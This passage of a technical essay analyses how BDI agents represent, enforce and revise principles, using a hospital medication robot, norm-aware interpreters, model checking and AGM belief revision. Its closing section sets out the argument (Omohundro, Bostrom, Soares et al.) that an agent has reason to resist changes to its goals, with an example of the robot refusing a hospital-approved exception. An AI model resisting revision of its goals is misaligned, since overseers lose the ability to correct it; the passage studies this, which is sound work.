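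Fisher and Ghidini also limit how deeply an agent reasons about beliefs, to save time. At the limit, the interpreter treats every further statement of the form "the agent believes φ" as false. A ban on giving a dose unless the robot believes the dose is verified would therefore make the robot withhold it, while a ban that applies only if the robot believes the dose is unverified would allow it.

### One decision in a BDI interpreter

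Most BDI programs run a repeating loop instead of building a logical model. Suppose a dose is due at eight o'clock and the log shows no verification:

1. The robot collects new events and updates its beliefs.
2. It selects an event to respond to, here "dose due".
3. It finds the plans that respond to this event and whose conditions it believes are true. Plan A gives the dose now, plan B asks the pharmacist to verify the prescription and then gives the dose, and plan C withholds the dose and calls a nurse.
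4. It chooses a plan and adds it to its intentions.
5. It carries out one step of an intention and returns to the start.

Principle 1 can act at several points in this loop.

| Where it acts | Effect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal generation | The robot does not adopt the goal of giving an unverified dose | A plan for another goal, such as relieving pain, may include an unverified dose |
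| Plan selection | The robot rejects plan A | The pharmacist may withdraw the verification after the robot has chosen plan B |
| Plan steps | The robot checks for verification immediately before the dose | The robot may have wasted time on a plan it cannot finish |

Checking before each step protects Principle 1 most reliably, because the check uses the robot's latest beliefs. Checking during plan selection is still useful, because it lets the robot choose a plan it can expect to complete.

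### Norms as events

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), Dignum, Morley and colleagues bring norms in early in the agent's loop. The program creates a "deontic event" whenever a norm or obligation starts to apply, and the agent looks for plans that respond to it, as it would for any other event. The paper rejects a simple filter on goals, which would make the agent obey every norm it could, so that the agent can decide whether to obey.

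An agent may have plans for responding to a norm besides the obvious one of doing what it requires. Dignum and colleagues mention an unscrupulous agent that leaves the country to escape an obligation. A robot with a duty to report could similarly switch off its network connection. The design therefore makes the agent aware of a principle without ensuring that the agent follows it.

Some duties depend on what the agent intends. For example, Al has made incompatible promises to Bob and Chris, and has a duty to tell the one he lets down. An ordinary loop would create this duty only after Al had chosen, when it might be too late to contact that person. Before the agent decides, the modified loop therefore adds the events that each choice could cause. Al then compares eight options, which range from doing Bob's task and telling Chris to doing nothing and telling nobody. Since Bob is his boss,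 a socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris, unless other norms intervene.

The robot would benefit from this too. If it must tell the charge nurse whenever it decides to withhold a dose, then before deciding, it should find out whether it can reach the nurse. Dignum and colleagues argue that programs should store norms explicitly because circumstances change, but for simplicity they assume the norms are fixed in advance. They illustrate the loop with only one example and report no experiments.

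### Narrowing a plan instead of discarding it

Some earlier programs enforced norms by removing whole plans from the library, which can exclude too much. If one patient's prescription is unverified, the robot should still be able to use its plan to give medicine to other patients. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI* (2012), address this with an interpreter called ν-BDI, in which norms can constrain the variables in a plan.

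In their flood example, a plan isolates a dangerous area X, evacuates everyone from X to another area Y, and reroutes traffic through an area Z. One norm forbids evacuation to an unsafe area. If areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the program creates a specific prohibition for each, with the constraints Y = 3 and Y = 6. It then attaches the opposite constraints, Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6, to the plan's evacuation step. The agent can still use the plan with any other destination. For obligations, the program attaches the constraints unchanged. For example, an obligation to reroute traffic through a nearby area limits Z to between X + 1 and X + 3.

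The number of comparisons grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan and the number of active norms. A robot with 50 plans of up to ten steps and 20 active norms would need at most 10,000 comparisons.

Prohibitions with several constraints need more care. Suppose the robot must not give more than 20 milligrams on wards numbered 5 or higher. A dose is then permitted if it is at most 20 milligrams *or* the ward is numbered below 5. Meneguzzi and colleagues reverse each constraint separately. If the program joins the reversed constraints with "and", it permits only doses that meet both, so it wrongly blocks a 10-milligram dose on ward 6.

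A norm in ν-BDI applies to a single action or fact, so Principle 1 cannot appear as d → v. The designer can put verification in the conditions that switch the norm on and off. With F for "forbidden", Principle 1 for one evening becomes:

⟨F give(P), patient(P), verified(P), p1⟩

The last entry is the norm's name. The prohibition on giving medicine to P begins when the robot believes that P is a patient and ends when it believes that P's prescription is verified. If the norm instead began when the robot believed that the prescription was *not* verified, a robot that could not read the log would be free to give the dose.

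### Choosing a plan by simulating it

In the 2012 version, the program attaches constraints to plans before it chooses one. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), simulate each plan instead. The program works out how every step would change the agent's beliefs, updates the norms after each step, and records which norms the plan fulfils or violates. It then calculates a score:

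score = value of the plan's goals + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

In a revised flood example, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the agent must not evacuate people there. It must also send emergency services to area 1 from area 2, 3 or 4. The same plan can use six combinations of areas. With no value for the goals and both weights set to 1, the results are:

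| People go to | Services come from | Prohibition | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent moves people to area 3 and sends services from area 4. The example shows that the method can find the one fully compliant version of a plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues also claim that their tests show the method needs a reasonable amount of computation, but they report no running times and leave a detailed analysis to future work.

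Scores are a weak way to enforce a principle. Suppose the robot's goal of giving the dose is worth 3 and the weights are still 1. If the pharmacist is available, plan B scores 4, because it achieves the goal and fulfils the prohibition, which ends without a violation. Plan A scores 2 and plan C scores 0. If the pharmacist is unavailable, plan B is not possible, so the robot chooses plan A and gives the unverified dose. A violation weight above 3 would prevent this, but the formula uses the same weight for every norm, so a minor rule about the order of visits would then count as much as Principle 1.

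Meneguzzi and colleagues mention that a program could block plans that violate norms instead of ranking them. The designer could likewise block plans that violate a principle and score the rest. The robot would then need a compliant plan that is always available, such as plan C, or it might be left with nothing to do.

The scoring method also affects how a designer should write principles. The program counts how many norms a plan violates, so breaking the same norm twice counts once. Because Principle 1 contains the variable P, the program creates a separate prohibition for each patient, and a plan that gives two patients unverified doses has two violations. The 2015 version covers obligations to achieve something but leaves obligations to maintain a condition for later work. The designer would therefore have to write Principle 2 as a prohibition on filing a false record. If that prohibition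 never ends, the program never counts it as fulfilled, so only a false record affects the robot's score.

Another weakness is the assumption that actions always succeed. If the step "ask the pharmacist to verify" lists verification as its effect, the simulation marks the prescription as verified as soon as the robot asks. When the robot carries out the step, the program also adds the expected effect to its incoming events, so the robot may wrongly believe that the prescription was verified. The designer should list only "request sent" as the effect and have the robot update its belief about verification from the pharmacy log.

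The program checks a plan against the norms when the robot selects it, but not again before each step. It also simulates each plan as if nothing else were happening. If the pharmacist withdraws the verification after the robot has chosen its plan, the robot still gives the dose. The program therefore needs to check a principle that forbids an irreversible act just before that step as well as at plan selection.

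### Checking every state in advance

Checks inside the loop protect the robot while it runs, but the designer may want to know beforehand that no run can break a principle. Model checking automatically works out which states a model of the program and its surroundings can reach, and checks whether a given formula is true of them. For Principle 1, the formula is inevitable □(d → v), which means that the robot never gives an unverified dose on any possible run.

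Suppose a robot gives a dose only if it believes the prescription is verified. The pharmacist may verify the prescription at any time, and the robot forms this belief by reading the log.

| State | Prescription verified | Robot believes it is verified | Robot has given the dose | When the state is reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | no | no | no | Always |
| s2 | yes | no | no | Always |
| s3 | yes | yes | no | Always |
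| s4 | yes | yes | yes | Always |
| s5 | no | yes | no | Only if the log can be wrong |
| s6 | no | yes | yes | Only if the log can be wrong |

If the log is always accurate in the model, the system can reach only s1 to s4, and Principle 1 holds in all of them. If the log can include a verification that never happened, the system can also reach s6, where the robot has broken the principle. The checker then returns "no" and can output the path from s1 through s5 to s6 as a counterexample.

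A weaker formula, inevitable □(d → BEL(v)), requires only that the robot believe that the verification has been done, and it holds in all six states. This shows that the program follows its own beliefs, but the patient's safety also depends on whether those beliefs are correct.

Yadav and Sardina adapt this kind of checking to BDI programs. They start from a logic in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do. Their version, BDI-ATLES, adds the goals and capabilities of BDI agents, where a capability is a set of plans. A BDI agent may then use only rational strategies, which means that at every moment it must carry out one of its plans whose condition is true and whose aim is one of the agent's current goals.

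In one example, two players compete to bring a piece of gold to a depot. One player starts at the depot, next to the gold, and can win if it has plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it. Without plans for picking up gold, it may lose, even though the physical situation is the same.

The same comparison is useful for principles. Suppose the robot's dispensing capability has one plan, which gives the dose if the prescription is verified. Every run that follows this plan satisfies Principle 1. If the designer adds an emergency capability whose plan gives the dose whenever the patient is in pain, some runs violate the principle, but only if the robot also has the goal of relieving pain. Without that goal, the emergency plan is not a rational choice. A positive result therefore holds only for the plans and goals that were checked, and the designer has to repeat the check after changing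 either.

If the robot belongs to group A, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□(d → v) means that it *can* keep the principle by choosing well, even if its plans also allow it to break the principle. To check whether the robot always keeps the principle, the designer should leave it out of A but still specify its plans and goals, so that the formula has to hold whatever those plans lead the robot to do. A robot with no plans for giving medicine would pass this test, so the designer also needs to check that the robot can treat patients. In BDI-ATLES, the designer can do this by testing whether something that is physically possible for the robot is also possible with its own plans and goals.

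The models in BDI-ATLES have no separate record of what each agent believes. A plan's condition counts as met when it is true, so the logic cannot represent a robot that has a false belief because of a faulty log. The 2012 version also covers only plans with a single action, so the designer would have to split plan B into several rules.

### How much checking costs

The number of states grows quickly. De Lima and colleagues calculate that a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of 50 needs about 5.5 × 10²³ states. Their framework avoids listing the states by describing them through the agents' belief bases. They prove that model checking in the framework is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the description. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

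They also built a checker that translates each question into a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists". They tested it on a version of the Bob example with many children, asking whether every child would rather have help with tidying than tidy alone.

| Children | Possible states | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2¹⁸ | 0.07 |
| 10 | 2¹⁸⁰ | 0.19 |
| 20 | 2³⁶⁰ | 0.57 |
| 40 | 2⁷²⁰ | 2.38 |
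| 60 | 2¹⁰⁸⁰ | 5.67 |

These times, from an ordinary laptop, show that a huge number of states does not by itself make checking impractical. But each child had only four beliefs, and the test covered a single question about preferences at one moment. The checker does not yet handle the part of the language that describes changes in belief, so the results are little help in estimating how long it would take to check a principle over every run of a BDI program.

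### When part of the program is learned

If a designer replaces part of the robot's program with a component that learns from data, the component's position in the loop determines what a proof still covers.

If the component forms beliefs, for example by reading a pharmacist's handwritten note, the designer can have the checker allow for any answer the component might give. The robot still gives a dose only when it believes that the prescription is verified, so □(d → BEL(v)) still holds. The stronger formula □(d → v) fails because the component may misread a note. Testing can estimate how often this happens but cannot prove that the formula holds. If the component accepts one in 1,000 unverified prescriptions as verified, a robot that handles 10,000 unverified prescriptions and acts on every acceptance will give about ten unverified doses.

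If the learned component chooses between plans, the checker can treat every available plan as a possible choice. The principle then holds if all of those plans comply. This is another reason to block forbidden plans before ranking the rest, since the learned component then affects only how well the robot does its job.

A component that writes new plans is harder to check, because the designer cannot inspect plans that do not exist yet. The robot could simulate each new plan before adopting it, as ν-BDI does, but the simulation is only as accurate as its description of what each action does. If the robot also learned that description, an error in it can make a forbidden plan look compliant. A fixed check right before each dose does not depend on the simulation, though it still depends on the robot's belief about verification.

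## How an agent can revise its principles

Suppose the medication robot withheld a dose yesterday and gives one today. Its beliefs, intentions or principles may have changed, and someone who sees only what the robot does cannot tell which.

| What changed | Example | Effect on the permitted set P |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Yesterday the log showed no verification, and today it shows one. | None. P still contains h1, h5 and h7, but today h1 is open to the robot. |
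| Intentions | A pharmacist verified the prescription on both days. Yesterday the robot intended to let the patient sleep (h5), and today it intends to give the dose (h1). | None. P contained both histories all along. |
| Principles | No pharmacist verified the prescription on either day. Overnight, the hospital dropped the requirement. | P now also contains h3. |

A designer can test whether the robot's principles have changed by restoring its beliefs and goals from yesterday. If it now gives a dose that it would have withheld yesterday, its principles have changed.

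The answer also depends on how general the principles are. If the robot's only principle is "follow the ward's current protocol", a new protocol changes the robot's beliefs about what it must do to follow the principle, but doesn't change the principle.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change now known as AGM, after their initials. Its three operations also work on a set of permitted histories. Let [φ] be the set of histories in which φ is true.

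- **Expansion** by φ removes every permitted history in which φ is false, leaving P ∩ [φ].
- **Contraction** by φ adds the histories closest to P in which φ is false, so that φ is no longer required.
- **Revision** by φ replaces P with the closest histories in which φ is true. Contracting by ¬φ and then expanding by φ gives the same result.

One history is closer to P than another if the old principles it breaks are a proper subset of those the other breaks. This is the set-inclusion ranking used earlier for breaches.

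If the hospital adds the principle that the robot must give every verified dose (v → d), expansion removes h5, in which the robot withholds a verified dose, and leaves h1 and h7.

If the hospital instead withdraws Principle 1, contraction has to add a history with an unverified dose. The candidates are h3 and h4, and h3 is closer because its record is truthful. P becomes {h1, h3, h5, h7}, so Principle 2 still holds. Adding h4 as well would have given up a second principle unnecessarily.

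An agent needs to revise its principles when a new one conflicts with the old ones. Suppose a flood closes the pharmacy, so that only h3, h4, h7 and h8 are possible and P shrinks to {h7}. The hospital then requires the robot to give every dose that is due. Expansion by d would leave P empty, because the robot gives no dose in h7. Revision instead selects h3, the closest history with a dose, so the robot gives up Principle 1 but still keeps a truthful record.

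In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues use six postulates for belief revision that are equivalent to AGM's. Some of these postulates are more convincing than others when applied to principles.

| Postulate | For beliefs | For principles |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The agent accepts the new information. | The robot adopts any principle that someone gives it. |
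| B2 | If the new information fits the old beliefs, the agent just adds it. | The robot just adds any principle that fits the old ones. |
| B3 | The result is consistent if the new information is. | P is not empty if the new principle is possible. |
| B4 | Wording makes no difference. | Splitting one principle into several makes no difference. |
| B5 and B6 | The agent keeps the closest possibilities that fit the new information. | The robot changes P as little as it can. |

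B1 is reasonable when the information comes from a reliable log, but it would let anyone who can instruct the robot rewrite its principles. A designer therefore needs a separate rule about whose instructions can change them. B4 rules out measuring closeness by the number of broken principles, because that number depends on how the designer divides the principles up.

Motamed and colleagues prove that a method of belief revision satisfies all six postulates exactly when it ranks every possible model by closeness to the old beliefs and chooses the closest ones that fit the new information. The postulates do not determine the ranking, so two robots can both satisfy them and end up with different principles.

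### Which principle yields first

Minimal change can leave a tie. Suppose the pharmacy is closed and the ward's software also rejects a truthful record of a withheld dose, which makes h7 impossible. The remaining histories are h3, h4 and h8. The robot breaks only Principle 1 in h3 and only Principle 2 in h8, so neither is closer to P than the other.

Entrenchment settles such ties by ranking principles according to how reluctant the agent is to give them up. If Principle 1 is more entrenched, the robot gives up Principle 2 and P becomes {h8}. If Principle 2 is more entrenched, P becomes {h3}. Without a ranking, the robot could permit both histories, but then neither principle would bind it, and it would only have to keep at least one of them on each occasion.

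The earlier rankings of breaches would also lead the robot to h8 if Principle 1 mattered more. But a robot that breaks Principle 2 still has the principle, so it ought to correct its false record afterwards. If it had given up Principle 2, it would no longer have that reason to correct the record. Revision is therefore the wrong response to a software fault that a technician will repair tomorrow.

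If φ implies ψ, then ψ must be at least as entrenched as φ, because an agent cannot give up ψ while keeping φ. An agent can therefore often replace a principle with a weaker version instead of abandoning it.

### An exception for emergencies

Suppose the hospital wants to let the robot give an unverified dose in an emergency. Let e mean that there is an emergency this evening. Each of the eight histories now has two versions, one with an emergency and one without, for a total of 16 histories.

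The old principles do not depend on e, so they permit h1, h5 and h7 whether or not there is an emergency, which makes six histories. The hospital replaces d → v with d → (v ∨ e), which allows a dose only if a pharmacist has verified the prescription or there is an emergency. With Principle 2 unchanged, this adds a seventh history, h3 with an emergency, in which the robot gives an unverified dose and records it truthfully. Principle 2 still forbids an unverified dose with a false record (h4), even in an emergency.

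This is a contraction, because it adds a history and removes none. It is also narrower than contracting by Principle 1 itself, which would add h3 in both versions and permit eight histories.

The exception lets the robot give the dose without requiring it to. In an emergency without verification, the robot may still choose h7 and withhold the medicine. To make the robot treat every emergency patient, the hospital also has to add e → d. The order of these changes matters.

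| Filter | Permitted without an emergency | Permitted in an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old principles | h1, h5, h7 | h1, h5, h7 | 6 |
| Old principles and e → d | h1, h5, h7 | h1 | 4 |
| Exception | h1, h5, h7 | h1, h3, h5, h7 | 7 |
| Exception and e → d | h1, h5, h7 | h1, h3 | 5 |

Adding e → d directly to the old principles is consistent, since four histories satisfy them all. Under B2, the robot therefore adds the new principle and changes nothing else. But none of the four histories contains an emergency without verification, so if one happens, the robot has no permitted option. It cannot prevent this, because it controls neither the emergency nor the pharmacist. For principles, the consistency test should require at least one permitted option for every combination of facts that the agent does not control. The revised principles pass this stricter test if the robot makes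 the exception before adding e → d.

Once the exception is in place, learning of an emergency changes the robot's beliefs but not P, so the robot may give a dose that it would have withheld a minute earlier. The exception also makes the robot depend on its beliefs about emergencies. If a false alarm leads it to give an unverified dose, the actual history is h3 without an emergency, which the new filter forbids.

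A designer can prepare such retreats in advance. Motamed and colleagues show that one class of revision methods amounts to giving each belief a finite list of successively weaker versions. The agent goes down the list until it finds a version consistent with the new information. The robot's list could be:

1. (d → v) ∧ t
2. (d → (v ∨ e)) ∧ t
3. d → (v ∨ e)

If the hospital orders the robot to give an unverified dose in an emergency, the order conflicts with version 1 but not version 2, so the robot adopts version 2 and stays truthful. If the pharmacy is closed, there is no emergency, and the software rejects truthful records, the robot has to move down to version 3 and withhold the dose. The list therefore serves as an entrenchment ranking, in which the robot gives up truthfulness before it gives up the limits on unverified doses.

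If no version fits, the method keeps only the new information. A sufficiently extreme instruction would then erase every principle on the list. Having the robot reject the instruction would be safer, but that means giving up B1.

### What carries over from revising intentions

Most formal work on revising an agent's commitments concerns intentions. In 2007, Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge introduced an influential distinction between strong and weak beliefs. Strong beliefs do not depend on what the agent intends to do, while weak beliefs assume that it will carry out its intentions.

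This distinction avoids the Little Nell problem, named after a heroine tied to a railway track. Her rescuer intends to save her and so believes that she will be safe. Rescuing her then seems unnecessary, so he drops the intention. With the distinction, he believes only in the weak sense that she will be safe, which gives him no reason to drop the intention.

The same distinction applies to principles. The robot can weakly believe that it will give no unverified dose and still strongly believe that it could, so it has a reason to check the log. When the hospital changes a principle, the robot must also drop any weak beliefs that depended on the old one. For example, once the emergency exception is in place, the robot can no longer assume that a pharmacist has verified every dose missing from the cabinet.

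Theories of intention revision also require an agent's beliefs and intentions to be coherent, which means that the agent could carry out its intentions if its beliefs were true. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot, Bobby, that intends to buy food and later cleaning equipment but has money for only one of them. The intentions are still coherent if Bobby could rob a bank between the two purchases. It may even follow in the logic that Bobby will rob the bank, if that is the only way to buy both.

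A coherence test for an agent with principles should therefore consider only permitted histories. Van Zee and colleagues also let a new intention displace older ones but never change beliefs about the world. A designer could protect principles in the same way, so that adopting an intention never changes P. If the robot adopted an intention it could fulfil only in h3, it would then have to drop that intention rather than its principle.

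Motamed and colleagues add probability to the test. Their example is Theo, who has $5 and wants to attend a concert that costs $5. If he goes to the ticket office, he has at least a 90 percent chance of attending. If he stays at home, he has at most a 1 percent chance of receiving a free ticket. He then considers buying a $5 drink as well, but he could do both only if he got the free ticket.

The two intentions are coherent if some way of acting achieves both with a probability above a threshold θ, which the designer chooses. With θ = 0, Theo can intend both. With θ = 0.05 he cannot, so if he adopts the intention to buy a drink, he drops the concert. He also drops the concert if he learns that the band has become famous and that the ticket office now offers at most a 1 percent chance.

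Dropping a plan that is unlikely to succeed frees Theo's money for something else, but applying the same rule to principles is harmful. If a fault left the robot with a 3 percent chance of filing a truthful record, a threshold of 0.05 would make it give up truthfulness just when it should be trying hardest to report the fault. An agent is also less likely to meet a standing requirement every time the longer the requirement lasts. If each record has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being truthful, the chance that 1,000 records are all truthful is about 37 percent. With a threshold of θ = 0.5, the robot would count as unable to keep a principle that it almost always follows.

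Another standard for revising intentions is that the agent should end up with the best ones available. Leask's *GROVE* presents a BDI agent that works out the ways it could interleave the steps of its plans, discards those it could not execute, and commits to the one it most prefers. In one example, a Mars rover tries to collect a rock and drops that intention when it finds that the rock is the tip of a huge boulder. It also drops its intention to put another rock in the collection bin if that rock has already slipped in by accident.

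Leask shows that GROVE is "weakly rational" by the standard of John Grant and colleagues. Their ideal agent has a consistent picture of its environment, and its intentions are optimal and compatible with one another and with that picture. The compatibility requirement also applies to principles, but the optimality requirement does not, because it favours having fewer principles. If P′ contains every history in P and some others, the best history in P′ is at least as good as the best in P, whatever the ranking. A robot that ranked histories by pain relief and could choose its own filter would never have a reason to choose the stricter one. Whoever revises the robot's principles needs a standard other than how well the robot can pursue its current goals.

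### When to reconsider a principle

An agent needs a reason to reconsider its principles before it revises them. Cariani compares several rules for reconsidering intentions using Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had their agent reconsider its target when a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set margin. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff had agents reconsider after a fixed number of steps, or only after finishing the current task. Agents that never reconsidered did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every step did better when it changed very fast.

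Cariani's own rule, mentioned earlier, compares options one feature at a time. For a feature i, such as a hole's value or distance, the agent reconsiders if:

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ scores an option on that feature, and each feature has its own threshold τᵢ. To protect Principle 1, a designer could set an infinite threshold for pain relief, so that no amount of pain could reopen it. The designer could still set a finite threshold for a different feature, such as the number of evenings this month on which the principles left the robot no permitted option. A high number of such evenings, unlike a high pain score, is evidence of a flaw in the principles.

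Reviews at fixed intervals also suit principles, because the reasons for a principle such as verifying prescriptions rarely change quickly. The Tileworld results give only limited support for this, since they measure points lost to slow or needless deliberation, not the harm caused by a bad principle.

Cariani takes reconsidering an intention to mean undoing the commitment and deliberating again. The robot should not reconsider a principle this way, because it would then be free to give unverified doses while it deliberated. It could instead send the case to the hospital's safety office and keep following the principle until the office decides.

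### Changing the ranking of worlds

Revision as described so far produces a new set of permitted histories but no new ranking of the histories outside it. The robot needs a new ranking the next time its principles conflict. Motamed and colleagues leave repeated revision to future work, but van Zee and colleagues extend their postulates to cover it.

Dynamic preference logic, which Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu helped to develop, changes the ranking directly. On an evening without verification, the possible histories are h3, h4, h7 and h8. If Principle 1 matters more than Principle 2, their order from best to worst is h7, h8, h3, h4. If the hospital now wants the robot to give the dose, there are several ways to change the order in favour of d.

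| Operation | Rule | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Radical upgrade | Every history with a dose moves above every history without one. | h3, h4, h7, h8 |
| Conservative upgrade | Only the best history with a dose moves to the top. | h3, h7, h8, h4 |
| Suggestion | The robot drops every preference for a history without a dose over one with a dose. | h3 above h4, and h7 above h8, with no ranking between the pairs |

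Both upgrades put h3 first, so the robot gives the dose and records it truthfully. A designer who looked only at the permitted set would miss the difference between the upgrades, which appears if a fault then makes every record false, leaving only h4 and h8. The robot gives the unverified dose after the radical upgrade, but withholds it after the conservative one because the hospital's request affected only the best case. After the suggestion, the two histories are unranked.

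The logic has an operator for the result of each change. For example, [⇑d]O(t) means that after a radical upgrade with d, a truthful record is obligatory. The formula is true here because t holds in h3, the new best history. A designer can use the axioms to translate such formulas into statements about the old order, and so check the effect of an upgrade before making it.

A radical upgrade is equivalent to putting the new requirement at the top of the robot's priority list, so after repeated upgrades the latest requirement always takes precedence, however important the older ones were. The designer can restore Principle 1 by upgrading with d → v, which returns the histories to their original order. But if the robot accepts upgrades from many people, the last person to upgrade it sets its top priority. To keep Principle 1 first, the designer has to insert new requirements below it.

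### Actions that create and end obligations

An agent's actions can also change its obligations. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) describe such changes in the situation calculus, a language where a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. Others had already extended this language to cover knowledge. Kalala and colleagues want to add obligation and to let programs reason about legal contracts. As in the obligation logic described earlier, they use an accessibility relation, O(s′, s), which means that situation s′ is acceptable from the standpoint of s.

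In one example, an agent walks to a door at time 20, which neither creates nor ends an obligation. Unlocking the door at time 30 creates an obligation to lock it. Locking it at time 40 ends that obligation and creates another, to notify a manager. Notifying the manager at time 50 ends the second obligation.

The difficulty is to describe these changes without also listing everything that each action leaves alone, which is known as the frame problem. Kalala and colleagues address it with a single axiom that determines O after any action. They state a theorem with three parts, although they omit the proof of the first for lack of space:

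1. An obligation-producing action makes its associated fact obligatory.
2. An obligation ends when an action makes the obligatory fact true.
3. Otherwise, the obligation persists.

The second part fails to end an obligation after the agent fulfills it. Suppose filing a false record obliges the robot to send a correction. After the robot sends it, an acceptable situation must result from sending the correction in a previously acceptable situation, and the correction must still be unsent. No situation meets both conditions. When there are no acceptable situations, everything is obligatory, including sending the correction. The proof assumes that at least one acceptable situation exists.

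Even if this problem were fixed, the theorem would not suit standing principles. An obligation to keep the medicine cabinet locked would end after the next action that left it locked, just as an achievement goal ends with success. Kalala and colleagues also limit obligations to facts and combinations of facts joined by "and", so Principle 1 would need a new fact, such as "the robot has complied".

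The agent in the door example never changes its principles. Unlocking the door only triggers the existing rule that anyone who unlocks it must lock it again. To represent a new principle, the designer would need an action that changes such a rule, for example "the safety office adopts the emergency exception". This action would add h3 with an emergency to P, and every other requirement would persist by default.

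## Fixing principles in advance or leaving them open to revision

A designer who knows how to revise a robot's principles still has to decide whether to allow it. The principles are fixed if the permitted set is the same at every time and in every situation that could arise. If P(s) is the set of histories permitted in situation s, the condition is:

P(s) = P(s′) for all reachable situations s and s′.

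A robot with fixed principles can still act differently from one evening to the next as its beliefs and intentions change. A fixed P can also contain an exception for emergencies if the designer includes it from the start.

Within one tree of futures, P is fixed if two conditions hold at the start of the evening for every formula φ built from d, v and t:

- **The robot never loses a requirement:** O(φ) → inevitable □O(φ)
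- **The robot never gains a requirement:** ¬O(φ) → inevitable □¬O(φ)

A designer could impose only the first condition, so that P can shrink but never grow. Nobody could then loosen the robot's principles, but any bad principle they added would be permanent. If the hospital added "give every dose that is due", only h1 would remain, and the robot would have no permitted option on an evening without verification.

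### The case for fixing principles

Fixed principles make a robot more predictable. Anyone who knows P can rule out h3 for next year without knowing what the robot will have experienced by then. However, P only rules histories out. It allows h1, where the robot gives the dose, as well as h5 and h7, where it withholds the dose, so a nurse who wants to know what the robot will do also needs to know its goals and beliefs.

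Fixing the principles in advance also means that a proof that the robot keeps them stays valid for longer. If a model checker has established that no run of the program includes an unverified dose, changing the principles later may mean repeating the check. But the proof also depends on a model of the ward, so it no longer applies if the hospital installs a less reliable pharmacy log, even though P is the same.

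Others can plan their work around a fixed principle. For example, nurses who know that the robot never gives unverified medicine can stop checking its prescriptions themselves. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may miss out on beneficial deals if its partners cannot trust it to do its part. Such an agent therefore has a reason to make honouring its commitments a final (terminal) goal and to let others verify that it has done so. The best reply to this case for fixed principles is that people often need notice of a change more than permanence. If the hospital announces a new rule a month ahead, the nurses can start checking again before it takes effect.

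Resistance to manipulation is probably the strongest reason to fix principles in advance. Suppose a robot's principles forbid it to give patients any dose of medicine that it cannot verify in a log. If arguments can change those principles, a persuasive visitor might talk the robot into giving an unverified dose. If the principles are fixed, the visitor has to deceive the robot about the facts instead, for example by adding a false verification to the log. But fixed principles can also help an attacker who knows them. Someone who wants patients to go without medicine only has to disconnect the log, because the robot will then withhold every dose it cannot confirm.

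### The case for leaving principles open

The designer cannot foresee every situation. A flood may close the pharmacy for a week, and a robot with no exception for floods would withhold medicine from everyone. One reply is that a fixed principle needs a safe fallback more than a complete list of exceptions. If the robot calls a nurse whenever it withholds a dose, the nurse can handle cases the designer did not foresee. But a flood might keep the nurses away too.

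A principle can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the designer defined "verified" as a ticked box in the pharmacy's software, which ticks the box automatically for repeat prescriptions. The robot would then give medicine that no pharmacist had checked, and a fixed definition would make the error permanent.

Defenders of fixed principles can reply that revisions may also be mistaken. The case for revision therefore depends on how well someone can tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose that, of 100 proposed changes, ten are improvements that each prevent five injuries and 90 are mistakes that each cause one. Accepting all of them prevents 50 injuries and causes 90, so keeping the original principles would be better. If a review accepts all ten improvements and blocks 80 of the mistakes, the changes prevent 50 injuries and cause only ten.

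The robot's role may also change. If the hospital moves it to a warehouse where no pharmacist works, Principle 1 may stop it from doing anything useful with medicine. The designer can avoid this without allowing revision by writing the principle as a fixed conditional that applies only while the robot treats patients. But the designer has to anticipate the kind of change. For example, that condition does not settle what the robot should do if the warehouse starts sending medicine directly to people's homes.

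### Whether an agent will resist revision

Even if the designer wants the robot's principles to be revisable, the robot may have a reason to prevent it. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make the expected number as high as possible. Bostrom gives a similar argument about final goals:

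1. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future.
2. It therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them.

The argument does not cover instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it finds a better means to its ends. It still applies when the agent knows that its designers meant to give it a different goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that the agent judges a proposed change by its current goal, and the intended goal usually scores badly by that standard.

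However, a reason to resist revision is not always decisive. Suppose a robot wants as few unverified doses on the ward as possible over the next 100 evenings. It expects none if it keeps its present principles and three if it accepts an exception for emergencies. If refusing the exception has no other consequences, it refuses. But if the hospital would respond by replacing it with a machine that gives eight unverified doses, accepting is better. A robot that counted only its own doses would let the hospital replace it, because it would then give none itself.

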